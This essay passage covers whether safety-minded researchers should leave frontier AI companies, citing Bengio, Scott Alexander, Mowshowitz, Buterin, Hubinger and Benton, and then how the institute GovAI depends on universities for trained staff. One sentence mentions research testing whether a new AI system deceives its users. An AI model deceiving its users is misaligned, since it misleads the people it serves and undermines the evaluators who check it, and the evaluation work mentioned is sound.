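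On 8 October the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped make modern AI possible, asked others to follow. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) argues that companies' safety teams are not slowing the race enough, because their work sometimes conflicts with the goal of making the next model easier to release. He also distrusts the reasons people give themselves for staying. He writes that for years he played down the risks of his own research because he loved it and wanted to continue.

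Bengio admits that company staff have far more information and resources than outsiders. He also has an interest in the outcome, because he wants to recruit them to LawZero, the Montreal non-profit he founded, which is trying to build safer AI. Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to LawZero, about 17 times what GovAI spent in 2025, so he can offer at least some of them a serious alternative to working at a company.

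The writer Scott Alexander's essay *Against SURA* argues for staying at AI companies. SURA stands for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness", his name for the view that safety-minded people and companies should stop building advanced AI whatever their rivals do. According to the summary in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Alexander would prefer a global pause but doubts it will happen. He argues that without one, people's safety will depend on the companies that build the most powerful systems, and that people will be in more danger if everyone who cared about safety has left those companies.

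Mowshowitz thinks Alexander is right to plan for a pause failing, but expects reasonable calls to quit to help on balance even if it does. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026) makes the more basic objection that "we are the good guys, so we should get there first" is also the reasoning of people who openly want to dominate the technology, and that it leads to the same race.

People with similar fears have made different choices. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, but he stayed and believes the company "is trying its best" (Smith, 2026, *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*). Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team to join METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI companies' systems. He says that competition pushes every leading company, not just Anthropic, to spend too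 little on safety (Benton, 2026, *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*).

The case for staying at an AI company is strongest for people whose research needs unreleased models, such as those testing whether a new system deceives its users. It is weaker for most governance researchers, who can study treaties and regulation from outside. As Dafoe's critic pointed out, a salary from an AI company also gives readers a reason to doubt their conclusions. The exception is a researcher who can change the company's safety policy, since outsiders can only recommend changes.

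### What independent institutes still need from universities

GovAI doesn't award degrees, and its main training programme is a three-month fellowship in which people complete a supervised research project. Three months is long enough for an economist to learn a lot about AI policy, but too short to teach someone economics. GovAI received 18,000 applications for the fellowship in 2025 and accepted 74 or 81 people (its report gives both figures). It says about 60% of its fellows have a longer-term job in AI governance a year later, and some of the others go on to graduate study.

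Universities also trained several of the people who run GovAI. Garfinkel has an Oxford doctorate in international relations, and Valerie Belu, the director of talent, has one in politics. Four of the five board members work at universities: Jeffrey Ding at George Washington, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh at Cambridge, Toby Ord at Oxford and Helen Toner at Georgetown. Ord was also on the board's predecessor when GovAI relaunched, so GovAI has kept a link with Oxford even though its staff have left the university.

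These biographies don't prove that a governance researcher needs a doctorate. GovAI's biography of its director of policy and research, Markus Anderljung, lists his work for the British Cabinet Office and on the EU's code of practice for AI, but mentions no degree. An institute that judges people by their reports can hire someone without the credentials a university would require.

GovAI relies on universities mostly for ordinary training in subjects such as economics, law and politics. It could probably survive if every university closed its AI governance centre, but it would soon have trouble recruiting if they stopped training social scientists. Universities pay much of the cost of that training, then lose some of the people they trained to institutes that can hire them faster.

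Researchers who leave a university for an independent institute or an AI company may find it hard to return. A political scientist who spent five years at a non-profit writing reports on mirror bacteria would have had less reason to write journal articles, but a political science department would still ask for them.
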